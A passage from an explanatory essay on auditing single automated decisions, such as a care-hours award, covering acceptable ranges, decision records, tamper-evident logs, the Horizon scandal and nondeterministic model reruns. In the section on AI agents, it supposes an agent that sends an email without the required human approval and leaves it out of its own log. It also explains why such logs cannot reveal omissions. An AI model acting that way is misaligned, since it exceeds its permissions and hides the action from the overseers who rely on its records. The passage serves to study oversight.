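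In Mrs Lind's case, too, the model might have ignored her fall, counted the housework twice and still arrived at 22 hours. An investor cares mostly about the total in the accounts, so a sound total from a bad method may do little harm. But Mrs Lind is entitled to have the policy applied correctly, so the auditor should report such faults even when the total is inside the range.

KPMG also said that auditors may find it impractical to repeat every calculation in a very large or proprietary model, and suggested testing the company's governance and controls over the model instead. KPMG expects this difficulty to grow as banks use machine learning to predict loan losses. Good controls, like a low overall error rate, are weak evidence that a single decision was acceptable. An independent range has the advantage that the auditor can build it from the case file and the policy without seeing inside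 the model.

### A fixed tolerance: food stamps

In the American food-stamp programme, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, each state regularly draws a random sample of the households that receive benefits. A reviewer then works out each household's eligibility and benefit from scratch, checking the facts with the household and with outside sources. This full re-analysis produces one correct figure because the programme's rules use a formula to calculate the benefit from a household's income, size and expenses.

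The reviewer compares the benefit the household received with the correct figure, and the state leaves small differences out of its official error rate. Congress set the threshold for these differences at $37 a month for the 2014 fiscal year and linked it to the cost of a low-budget diet for later years. The threshold was $57 for the 2025 fiscal year. Because it can change every October, an auditor should use the figure for the year of the decision.

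With a threshold of 57 dollars, if a household received 250 dollars but should have received 291, the 41-dollar error does not count towards the error rate. If the household should have received 310, the full 60-dollar error counts, not just the 3 dollars above the threshold.

A *tolerance* of this kind only determines which errors are large enough to count in a statistic about the state. It does not set an acceptable range for a household's benefit. The first household was entitled to 291 dollars, so 250 was still wrong, and an auditor who used the tolerance to call that benefit acceptable would be misusing it.

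A fixed tolerance is known beforehand and is the same for all cases, and nobody can adjust it to make a particular decision pass. But it takes no account of circumstances. An error of 50 dollars is trivial in a benefit of 900 dollars and serious in one of 60. A care agency could adopt a tolerance of, say, half an hour a week for its own error statistics on the set tasks, but not for Mrs Lind's supervision time, because a tolerance has to be measured from a correct figure and the policy does not supply one.

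### Asking independent assessors

Where a policy calls for judgement, an auditor can give the case to several competent people and see what they decide. In Mrs Lind's case, each assessor should receive the same four documents and the same policy, and work alone. They should not know that the model proposed 22 hours or that she asked for 30. RSM International says that auditors naturally tend to anchor on initial expectations or known information, and assessors who had seen either number might do the same.

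Professionals often disagree more than their employers expect. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an experiment in which an insurance company's underwriters independently priced the same realistic cases. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two prices by the average of those prices. The median result was 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Daniel Ho found that food-safety inspectors in an American county who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code.

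Suppose five assessors review Mrs Lind's file and award 21, 24, 25, 26 and 30 hours a week. Any two of them differ by 4 hours on average, which is 16% of the mean award of 25.2, so they agree much more closely than the underwriters did. If the acceptable range runs from the lowest figure to the highest, her award of 22 hours passes. If the range is the middle half, 24 to 26, her award is 2 hours a week too low, or 104 hours a year.

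The full range is justified if all five assessors are competent, read the file correctly and applied the policy as written. The policy and the evidence can then support every figure, so the auditor has no criterion for rejecting 21. The middle half is justified if the auditor cannot find out how the assessors reached their figures, because one careless assessor can stretch the full range by several hours but has much less effect on the middle half. An agency might also choose the middle half because it wants similar people to get similar awards and is willing to hold software to a stricter standard than its staff.

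The middle half of five assessors' figures, from the second lowest to the second highest, is a very strict standard. A sixth assessor from the same pool would have only a 2 in 6 chance of giving a figure within that range, so an auditor who used it would reject, on average, two-thirds of the awards that comparable human assessors would make. Even the full range of five figures would exclude a third of them. With 19 assessors, the full range would exclude only a tenth, but it would also be more likely to include somebody's mistake.

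Five figures are also too few to say exactly where the middle half lies. Taking the second and fourth figures gives a range of 24 to 26 hours, which puts the award of 22 two hours too low. Another common convention takes the midpoint of the two lowest figures and the midpoint of the two highest. That gives 22.5 to 28, which puts the award only half an hour too low. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing how the award compares with the assessors' figures.

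### Separating error from legitimate disagreement

Some of the assessors' disagreement may come from mistakes, which don't widen the set of awards that the policy supports. The food-safety inspectors all had the same written code, so when two disagreed about whether a kitchen broke it, at least one was often wrong. Ho found that regular peer review made the inspectors more consistent, which suggests that they had been making mistakes rather than using discretion the code gave them.

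The auditor can look for mistakes by asking each assessor for a breakdown. Suppose the assessor who gave 30 hours had entered 3 hours of housework twice, so the figure should have been 27. Suppose also that the assessor who gave 21 had taken off 2 hours because Mrs Lind's daughter cooks at weekends, and the other four had not. If the policy does not allow that deduction, 21 becomes 23. If it does, the other four must also take off 2 hours.

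| | Original figures | Corrected, no deduction for family cooking | Corrected, with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five awards (hours) | 21, 24, 25, 26, 30 | 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 |
| Full range | 21–30 | 23–27 | 21–25 |
| Award of 22 against the full range | passes | 1 hour short | passes |
| Middle half (second to fourth figure) | 24–26 | 24–26 | 22–24 |
| Award of 22 against the middle half | 2 hours short | 2 hours short | passes |

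The corrections reduce the width of the range from 9 hours to 4. They also settle most of the argument about which range to use, because the award fails against both ranges if the policy forbids the deduction and passes against both if the policy allows it. The finding now depends on what the policy means, which the auditor can investigate, instead of on a statistical convention.

The remaining 4 hours may still not be legitimate disagreement. The auditor can test this by giving each assessor the same file again some months later, with the name changed. If an assessor awards 24 hours the first time and 27 the second, a settled view of the policy can't explain the difference, and the auditor should treat much of the spread as inconsistency. If each assessor gives roughly the same figure both times and can defend it from the policy, the policy probably does allow that much variation.

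This method takes too long to use for every complaint. If each assessment takes four hours, a panel of five needs 20 hours per case, and the 248 complaints in the earlier example would take 4,960 hours. An agency could instead use panels to set ranges for typical cases, publish those ranges with the reasons for them, and convene individual panels only for people with unusual circumstances.

### Reserving cases for human decision

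An agency can also collect human judgements routinely, before anyone complains. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for staff to decide by hand. They call this *prospective benchmarking* and expect it to help agencies, courts and the public find and correct errors in automated decisions.

Sunnyvale, a Californian city that became a model of measured performance in the 1990s, illustrates the need for a benchmark. When the city's performance index fell, officials changed its weights, and when that did not help, they abandoned the overall measure. An agency that defines its own measure of success can make a poor system look good. Reserving cases at random makes this harder, because the agency cannot choose cases that it knows the system handles well.

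For the comparison to be useful, the system must also process the reserved cases, and the staff deciding them must not see its results. The staff should also work without related software. Engstrom and Ho describe tools at the US Social Security Administration that group similar disability cases, pick out likely awards and flag errors in judges' draft decisions. If staff relied on such tools for the reserved cases, their decisions would no longer be an independent check on the system.

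Suppose Mrs Lind's agency reserves 300 of its 10,000 applications, and two caseworkers decide each one separately. If the caseworkers differ by 4 hours on average, and the model differs from each of them by about the same amount, then the model matches a caseworker about as well as another caseworker does. With only one caseworker per case, the agency could not tell how much of the difference between the model and the caseworker was the model's error and how much was ordinary variation between caseworkers.

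The reserved cases can also show how much two caseworkers usually differ on a person with given needs, and the auditor can use that spread as a first estimate of the range. This estimate is less reliable for unusual people. If 3% of applicants have a rare condition, a random sample of 300 will contain about nine of them. Mrs Lind, who fell between the home visit and the decision, may have no close match in the sample. The auditor would then need to ask assessors about her own file.

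### Models that are equally good

Statistical models, like rules and human judgements, can be used to set the acceptable range, because several models may be equally accurate overall but decide some individual cases differently. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*.

The formal definition starts with a class of models, F, such as all scoring formulas that add up weighted answers from an assessment form. Each model f has a loss, L(f), which measures how badly its predictions fit the data. Let f* be the model with the lowest loss. The set of nearly equal models is then

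S(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where ε is the extra loss that the agency is prepared to treat as unimportant. For one person, the auditor collects the results that all the models in S(ε) would give. If they all give the same result, the choice among these models did not affect her. If they give different results, her outcome depended partly on which of several equally defensible models the agency happened to use.

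Choosing between models of similar accuracy can change the predictions for many people. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun searched for competing models on the COMPAS data about American defendants. One model that was 1% less accurate than the best gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of the defendants. For 44% of defendants, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was used.

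The choice of ε determines how wide the range is, so it needs a justification, which measurement error can provide. If an agency tests a model on 1,000 cases and finds it 90% accurate, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. Another model that scores 89.5% on a test of that size may be just as good. A much larger ε would admit models that the agency has reason to think are worse, widening the range with results it would not defend.

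Suppose the home care agency used a statistical model instead of a language model, and the best version missed experienced assessors' awards by 2 hours on average. Versions that miss by up to 2.1 hours on average might give Mrs Lind anything from 21 to 25 hours. That would show that the agency's figure of 22 depended partly on which version it happened to choose. It would not show that 21 is acceptable under the policy, because the models predict assessors' past awards, whether or not those awards were right. The spread between models is therefore useful for finding cases that need a closer look, but it can't set the acceptable range by itself.

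### What if everyone agrees and is wrong?

Close agreement can also mislead. If past assessors routinely ignored the risk of night-time falls, every model trained on their awards will tend not to account for it either. These models might all give Mrs Lind 22 hours, and so might five assessors who trained in the same office. The range would then be very narrow and in the wrong place.

An auditor can reduce this risk by using evidence from other people or other data. The food-stamp reviewers do this when they check facts with the household instead of relying on the state's file. The auditor can also include assessors from another agency, or a specialist in falls. Most importantly, the auditor has to compare the reasons behind the awards with the policy. If the awards leave out a need that the policy covers, the range is unacceptable even if they agree closely.

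Later events also help set the range, as they do in financial auditing. If people with awards like Mrs Lind's often fall again when they are alone, the usual award is probably too low for living safely at home. But the auditor should be careful about hindsight when judging an individual case. ISA 540 does not require financial auditors reviewing earlier estimates to question judgements that were appropriate on the information available at the time. If Mrs Lind falls again a month after the award, that alone does not make 22 hours unacceptable. The fall matters if it reveals a need that already existed when the award was made and that a proper reading of her file would have found.

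### When the range is too wide

If the acceptable range includes every competent person's answer, it may be so wide that almost any decision falls within it. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 American federal judges to sentence the same defendants from identical files. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. If any sentence a qualified judge might impose were acceptable, an auditor would have to accept both sentences.

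If the range is wide, the auditor should first follow the advice in ISA 540 and check whether the evidence supports the amounts near each end. In Mrs Lind's case this removed 5 of the 9 hours. If the range is still wide, the auditor should not force it to be narrow, because that would mean rejecting awards without being able to say what is wrong with them. The auditor should instead report the range with the finding. For example, "acceptable, within a range of 21 to 30 hours" gives Mrs Lind much more information than "acceptable".

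A wide range can also mean that the policy has left an important question open. Mrs Lind's main complaint is that she is alone every evening. A one-hour visit each evening would take 7 hours a week, so a range 9 hours wide can contain both an award with daily evening visits and an award with none. An auditor who accepted 22 hours because it fell within that range would not have addressed her complaint. The agency should decide whether its policy requires evening supervision for someone with poor balance who has recently fallen at night. Until it does, the auditor can report that the policy doesn't settle the question, but should not treat that gap as evidence that the model's decision was correct.

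### Yes-or-no decisions

Some decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, have only two possible outcomes, but the judgement behind them may still have an acceptable range. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, but its policy concerns the applicant's actual risk, and the model's score is only evidence of that risk. If the evidence supports any estimate from 11% to 14%, only refusal is acceptable. If it supports any estimate from 9% to 13%, the auditor should accept either approval or refusal.

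The answer changes if the policy is to refuse anyone whose *score* from a particular model exceeds 10%. A score of 10.1% then requires a refusal, and the auditor only has to check whether the inputs were right and whether the lender may lawfully use such a rule. Many benefit decisions work the same way. If the law gives a benefit to people who earn less than 2,000 dollars a month, the auditor should find out what the person earned instead of building a range around it, because earnings are a matter of fact.

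Cut-offs also give nearly identical people opposite outcomes. One applicant scores 9.9% and gets the loan, while another, who earns slightly less, scores 10.1% and does not. In *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (2022), Jane Bambauer, Tal Zarsky and Jonathan Mayer argue that developers should remove such a difference in treatment when it comes from an inaccurate model. They think the answer is less clear when the small difference between applicants does help predict the outcome, because accuracy, equity and proportionality can conflict, and people have to choose between them.

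An auditor can test for their distinction. Suppose an applicant's score jumps from 4% to 15% when her monthly income falls by 10 dollars. No plausible account of borrowing explains such a jump, and the model probably fits a coincidence in its training data. If the same change moves her score only from 9.9% to 10.1%, the model has treated the two cases almost identically, and the lender's cut-off separates them. Moving the cut-off to 11% would not help, because it would separate another pair of similar cases.

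The second applicant therefore cannot show that her refusal was unacceptable just by pointing to the first applicant. But she can fairly ask why such a small difference should have such a large effect. A lender could offer people near the line a smaller loan, or have a person review everyone who scores between 9% and 11%. Some applicants would still narrowly miss a review that others with almost the same score receive, but missing a review usually does less harm than losing a loan. People just below a boundary between two Support at Home funding levels have the same complaint.

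Small factual errors also matter more near a cut-off. If a lender overstates an applicant's debts by 100 dollars, the error may not change the outcome for somebody who scores 4%, but it could be the only reason somebody who scores 10.1% is refused. The auditor should check the inputs most carefully in cases where either outcome looks reasonable.

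## What can the records of a decision prove?

An auditor who judges Mrs Lind's award needs to know what information the agency had, which policy it applied and what its caseworker did. Most of the evidence for this is in the decision record, which includes a *log*, the time-stamped entries that a system writes as it runs, and material from people, such as a caseworker's notes. An agency can store thousands of log entries about a case and still have no record of why it awarded 22 hours rather than 25.

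### What the record of the award should hold

| Field | What it would hold for Mrs Lind | Which checks it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | The exact text that reached the model | Facts; forbidden factors, because the text may reveal her sex |
| Data sources | Who supplied each document or entry | Facts |
| System version | The model and software release that ran that day | Rule and forbidden factors, through later tests |
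| Settings or prompt | The full instructions to the model, and any setting that makes its output vary | Rule; forbidden factors |
| Rule applied | The policy version, the set minutes for each task, and the agency's reading of unclear words | Rule; judgement |
| Raw output | The model's figure and reasons before anyone edited them | Rule, including arithmetic; judgement |
| Threshold | Any cut-off that changed how the agency handled the case | Rule; judgement |
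| Human changes | Which documents the caseworker opened, what the caseworker changed, and why | Facts; judgement |
| Times | When each document arrived, when the model ran and when the caseworker accepted | Facts; rule; judgement |

The file an auditor sees months later can differ from the inputs the model received. Suppose the assessor visited Mrs Lind on 3 March and she fell on 12 March. The model ran at 14:10 on 16 March, and the discharge note reached the agency at 9:05 on 17 March. The caseworker opened the model's proposal at 11:02 that day and accepted it at 11:03. The file now contains four documents, but the model could have received only three, because the discharge note arrived after it ran. The caseworker could have read the note, which had arrived two hours earlier. One minute is too short to read the file, but the caseworker may have read it before opening the proposal. A log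 of the documents the caseworker opened would help to establish whether they did.

A threshold can matter even when the model outputs a number of hours rather than a score. If awards above 25 hours need a second approval, a busy caseworker has a reason to award no more than 25. The auditor would not know to ask about this unless the threshold was in the record.

With fixed-rule software, the "rule applied" field can identify the rule that produced the result, but with a language model it shows only which policy the agency put in the prompt. An auditor can also use the recorded system version and settings to rerun the case, which is a separate kind of evidence.

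Few logs include the options that somebody considered and rejected. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared an ordinary log of software approvals with a fuller record that also lists the policies applied, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. An auditor could answer two of Chernov's six audit questions from the ordinary log and all six from the fuller record, though Chernov designed both the record and the questions. In Mrs Lind's case, a note that the caseworker considered and rejected 25 hours would be good evidence that somebody exercised judgement.

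### Records from before and after the decision

A record of the day of the decision leaves out choices that people made months or years earlier. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations keep records of the whole process, so that somebody can later review either one decision or the entire system. They call this *reviewability*. The idea comes from English administrative law and its focus on how officials reach their decisions. Cobbe and her co-authors divide the process into four stages:

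- Commissioning covers the purpose of the system, the assessment of its risks and the contracts with suppliers. These papers might show that Mrs Lind's agency bought the model to reduce spending on supervision.
- Model building covers collecting and preparing data, training the model and testing it. The test results might show that nobody tried the model on people who had recently fallen.
- Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences. Most of the fields in the table belong here, and so does any later check on how Mrs Lind managed with 22 hours.
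- Investigation covers audits and disclosures, including who received which records and when.

Records from the early stages will seldom prove that a particular award was wrong. An agency that wanted to spend less on supervision may still have given Mrs Lind enough. But if the records showed that purpose, the auditor would have reason to examine her supervision time closely. The contracts can also determine whether an audit is possible. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because a supplier owned the system and intellectual-property rights protected it.

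In their framework, Cobbe and colleagues ask organisations to record only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to its reviewers. Recording everything can make the important records harder to find, and could let more people see Mrs Lind's medical details. They also insist that organisations record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. For example, an instruction in a manual to read the whole file doesn't show that Mrs Lind's caseworker read it.

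They argue that a reviewer can often check whether a decision took account of the relevant information by looking at the factors the model's designers chose, the training data, the inputs and the outputs, without understanding how the model works. This is convincing when something is missing. If the discharge note was not among the inputs, the model cannot have considered it. But if the note was there, the record does not show whether it made any difference to the 22 hours. The same is true of Mrs Lind's sex. Records can rule out the influence of information only if it never reached the model, directly or through other details.

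### Ten questions for a decision record

Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to later work. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes one for individual decisions. A record is *sufficient* if what it states about the decision is true and if a reader can use it in four ways. With only the record and the documents it cites, the reader must be able to explain the outcome, see how far anyone may rely on it, work it out again or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes argues that these uses require answers to ten questions. For Mrs Lind, the answers might be:

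1. What did somebody claim, and who claimed it? Mrs Lind claimed that she needs 30 hours of help a week.
2. Why was the claim not already settled? The policy leaves supervision time to judgement.
3. On what material did the agency decide? It used the assessor's form, the doctor's letter and the daughter's note.
4. Who or what decided? A named caseworker accepted a model's proposal.
5. Under which rule, and how did the agency apply it? It added up the set minutes in the current policy, then allowed a stated number of hours for supervision.
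6. What is the outcome, and where and for how long does it apply? She gets 22 hours a week at her present address for a year.
7. What does the outcome not establish? It does not establish that she is safe alone at night.
8. What must stay true for the outcome to hold? Her daughter must go on cooking at weekends.
9. Can somebody work out the decision again? Anyone can repeat the sum for the set tasks, but not the caseworker's judgement.
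10. On what grounds and where can she challenge it? She can send new medical evidence to a named review office.

Mrs Lind's award letter gives the number of hours and mentions "moderate needs" and "family support", so it answers few of these questions. The eighth question is easy to overlook. If the agency reduced her hours because her daughter cooks for her, and the daughter then moves away, the award loses part of its basis. Mrs Lind can only know this if the cooking is recorded as a reason for the reduction.

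The questions are meant for claims that neither inspection nor a mechanical rule can settle. If a formula determines a benefit from a person's income, an ordinary log of the calculation may be enough. Brandes developed the questions with three cases in mind: a label in a dataset, a photograph for an advertising campaign and a change in a register of clinical trials. Brandes did not test whether readers could use the resulting records better than conventional ones. Using the questions for a care award is therefore a reasonable extension, but one without direct evidence.

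### Why a completed form proves little

A record can have an entry in every required field and still be useless. If the reasons in Mrs Lind's record were "needs assessed in line with policy", they would fit any applicant. "Discharge note considered, three hours added for supervision" is specific, but it is false if the caseworker never opened the note. A specific and true record can also describe a wrong decision, such as one in which the agency counted only six days of washing and dressing in a week.

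Brandes calls these four properties conformance (the form is complete and consistent), adequacy (the answers are specific), fidelity (the answers are true) and merits (the decision is right). Software can check conformance, but a reader has to judge adequacy, and checking fidelity requires evidence from outside the record. A sufficient record must be adequate and true, but the decision it describes can be wrong, because a true record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the mistake.

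To illustrate what software can check, Brandes wrote three artificial records and made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. The basic check, which tests whether a record has the required structure, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, in which Brandes had emptied a field, removed an entry needed for that type of decision, or made two entries contradict each other. Three further checks caught these defects. The results don't show how often checks would catch defects in real records, because Brandes also wrote the checks and designed each one for the defects it caught.

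Single examples from the study are better evidence, since one is enough to show that something can happen. The basic check accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to hold answers to the ten questions were empty. All four checks accepted a false record in which Brandes had rewritten a split vote as a unanimous one. They also accepted a truthful record of a decision that misapplied its own rule. A reader could find that mistake by applying the rule to the evidence listed, but would need another source to discover the altered vote.

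Brandes then examined real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and platforms send a version of those reasons to a public database. The database's fields fully answer four of the ten questions and partly answer two. There is no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can work out the decision again, or how to challenge it.

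Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for this. A stricter reading of the coding rules raised the number to 24. One good statement explained that the platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it did not use, and named them. A different statement had only the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

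A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work, but no independent person repeated the coding. The sample contains 25 of the database's more than 4.7 billion statements, and 23 of them came from a single day. Users may have received more information than the public versions contain, since the law requires platforms to tell them how to challenge a restriction. The sample cannot show how common empty reasons are, but it shows that a platform can fill in a required field without supplying the information required.

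### Reasons given at the time

An agency that left the reasons field almost empty may offer a fuller explanation after someone complains. American courts distrust such explanations. In *Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds that the record shows the agency relied on. In *Regents* (2020), as Brandes recounts, the Court limited review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action".

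*Regents* concerned the Trump administration's decision in 2017 to end DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the country as children. The government first said that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, a new secretary of homeland security added policy reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider these because the original decision had not been based on them.

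The court justified the rule on practical grounds, saying that it makes agencies accountable for the decisions they actually took and spares the people affected from arguing against reasons that keep changing. Reasons given after a complaint are also unreliable evidence, because by then the agency knows which objection it has to answer and can write a reason to fit. A reader cannot distinguish that reason from one the official really had.

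An agency may still expand on a reason it gave at the time. If its explanation lacks the detail a court needs to review it, the court can ask for more, and the agency can also make a new decision with new reasons. Mrs Lind's agency would be expanding on its letter if it explained that "family support" meant two hours a week of cooking by her daughter. If it said that the caseworker considered the fall but thought a bed rail would be enough, that would be a new reason, because the letter mentions neither the fall nor a bed rail.

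The bed rail may help the auditor judge whether 22 hours is within the acceptable range, since a rail could reduce the supervision Mrs Lind needs. But it is weak evidence that the caseworker thought about the fall. For that, the auditor should ask for something that already existed on 17 March, such as an email ordering the rail. A new explanation from the language model would be even weaker evidence, because the model would generate it after the decision.

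Dates in the record help only if they are reliable. One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but the creation date is also an entry that somebody could have typed in later. The auditor therefore needs to know how far to trust the log.

### Unaltered, complete and true

A log is unaltered if nobody has changed its entries since the system wrote them, complete if it contains every event that it should, and true if its entries describe what happened. The "tamper-proof" logs that suppliers often advertise may be incomplete or false even if they are unaltered.

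The usual protection against tampering is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. In a chain, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

where H is the hashing method and h(n) is the code for entry n. Suppose entry 40 records the arrival of Mrs Lind's discharge note. If somebody deletes it, the codes from that point on no longer match the entries.

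An agency that controls the whole log can still delete entry 40 undetected by recalculating every later hash. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, does not help if the agency holds the key, because the agency can sign the new version. Giving someone outside the agency a copy of the latest hash makes such changes detectable. If the auditor receives a copy every night, the agency cannot rewrite yesterday's entries without the auditor finding out.

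None of this protects against omissions or false entries made before the software calculates the hash. Suppose the caseworker ran the model three times on Mrs Lind's file and got 26, 24 and 22 hours, but the system logged only the run that the caseworker accepted. The chain would be intact even though two runs were missing from the log. It would also be intact if the caseworker had ticked a box marked "all documents read" without reading them.

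*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log alone cannot show whether anything was left out of it. The paper concerns AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions such as sending emails. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders, and the agent's log lists two emails, both with approvals. Those may be the only two it sent, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. Calling the claim true would be wrong if there was a third email, and calling it false would be wrong if there wasn't. The only safe verdict is that the log does not settle the question. Signatures and hashes don't help, because the third email was never in the log.

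The proof assumes that the firm may leave events out of its log but never invents them. If the firm may also invent events, the log is even weaker evidence. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the software that ran the agent detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

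The auditor therefore needs a second record that the audited party does not write. In an invented example, an auditor named Zhao compares the agent's log with logs from the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, and from a server that stores approvals. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in a chat window, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, that single email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao would report that the records do not establish whether anybody approved it, and would report the lost log as a separate failing.

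The gateway also shows four emails with attachments, but the agent's log lists three. The log may have left one out, or a person may have sent one from the same account. An auditor can use a mismatch between two records to decide where to look, but the mismatch alone does not show which record is wrong.

If an outside company runs the language model and charges for each request, the second record for Mrs Lind's award might be the company's bill. A bill for three requests on 16 March, where the agency's log shows one, would disprove a claim that the caseworker ran the model only once. A bill for one request would support that claim, provided the caseworker had no other way to run the model. Similarly, the hospital's records can confirm when it sent the discharge note.

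A claim such as "the agency logged everything" is much easier to disprove than to prove. One proven omission disproves it, but an auditor can confirm it only with an independent record that would have captured any omission. EU rules will require some high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but Zhao points out that the rules do not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

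Some facts leave no independent trace. An auditor can use a second system to confirm that the caseworker opened the discharge note, but not that they understood it. People also adjust records when they expect scrutiny. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Shreya Chappidi and colleagues (2025), which Brandes cites, most of those who reported changes from record-keeping described them as positive, but some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

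### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the Post Office scandal, British courts treated a computer system's records as reliable when they were not. Subpostmasters ran local branches under contract, and a system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015.

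In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could make branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The figures could therefore be wrong from the start, and a subpostmaster could not rule out later changes. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

Until 2000, English law required a party who relied on a computer's record in a criminal case to prove that the computer was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this requirement removed because prosecutions could fail on technical grounds. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

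A defendant can rebut the presumption. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once someone shows the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove it worked. But a subpostmaster usually had only the branch's own records, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the information about faults.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the wrongful Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and warns that no change to the presumption that computers work correctly could stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made concealment more effective. It let prosecutors stay silent about Horizon's faults, when they would otherwise have had to produce evidence about them to prove that the system worked.

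The ministry also objects that requiring proof every time that every device worked would slow trials down, because a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. The ministry suggested that the law might distinguish ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. An auditor can make a similar distinction. A scanned letter from Mrs Lind's doctor needs little checking unless something contradicts it. The auditor should check an entry that the system generated, such as "four documents processed", against a second source if the finding depends on it. The auditor should also ask the agency for its list of known faults and corrections, because Mrs Lind cannot find them herself.

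Reform has been slow. The ministry took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence. The presumption was still in place in March, when peers discussed dealing with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. One peer complained that this approach would not address the "absurdity" of holding computer evidence to be reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, according to UK Parliament.

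In the same debate, Lord Beamish said that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal to reach court over Capture, an accounting program that branches used before Horizon. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how people in that position could contest a computer's record without proper access to the system that produced it.

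## What can tests of the system prove about one decision?

An auditor with black-box access can experiment on a system as well as read its records. In a *rerun*, the auditor runs the recorded inputs through the same version of the system to see whether it gives the same outcome. In a *counterfactual test*, the auditor changes one feature of the case to see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also submit many cases similar to the disputed one to look for unstable or forbidden influences. These tests can reveal what influenced the decision to give Mrs Lind 22 hours, but the auditor still needs to know the acceptable range to judge whether 22 hours was enough.

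### What a rerun must hold fixed

Fixed-rule software should give the same result for the same answers, so one rerun is enough to check the record. If the recorded answers produce funding level 4 today but the record shows level 3, somebody has changed the code or the answers, or the record is wrong.

For a language model, the auditor needs the exact inputs, instructions, version and settings from the decision record. The agency should also have kept any past cases the system looked up and, where possible, a note of the software and type of hardware that ran the model.

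Testers can easily fail to record which version of a model they tested. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers requested a model as "jev-latest" and did not log which version responded in their main runs. They could tell which version it probably was only because a separate test on the same day had logged it. An agency that requests the "latest" model in March and again in September may be testing two different models.

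The auditor must also rerun the case with the file as it stood when the model ran. If the log is correct and the model ran before Mrs Lind's discharge note arrived, the rerun should include only the other three documents, because adding the note would test the model on a different file.

### Why identical inputs can give different awards

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same input should produce the same output every time.

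In practice it often isn't. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains, the resulting error is tiny, but it can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text can differ too. Mrs Lind's award could therefore depend on how busy the server was at 14:10.

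He asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After he rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

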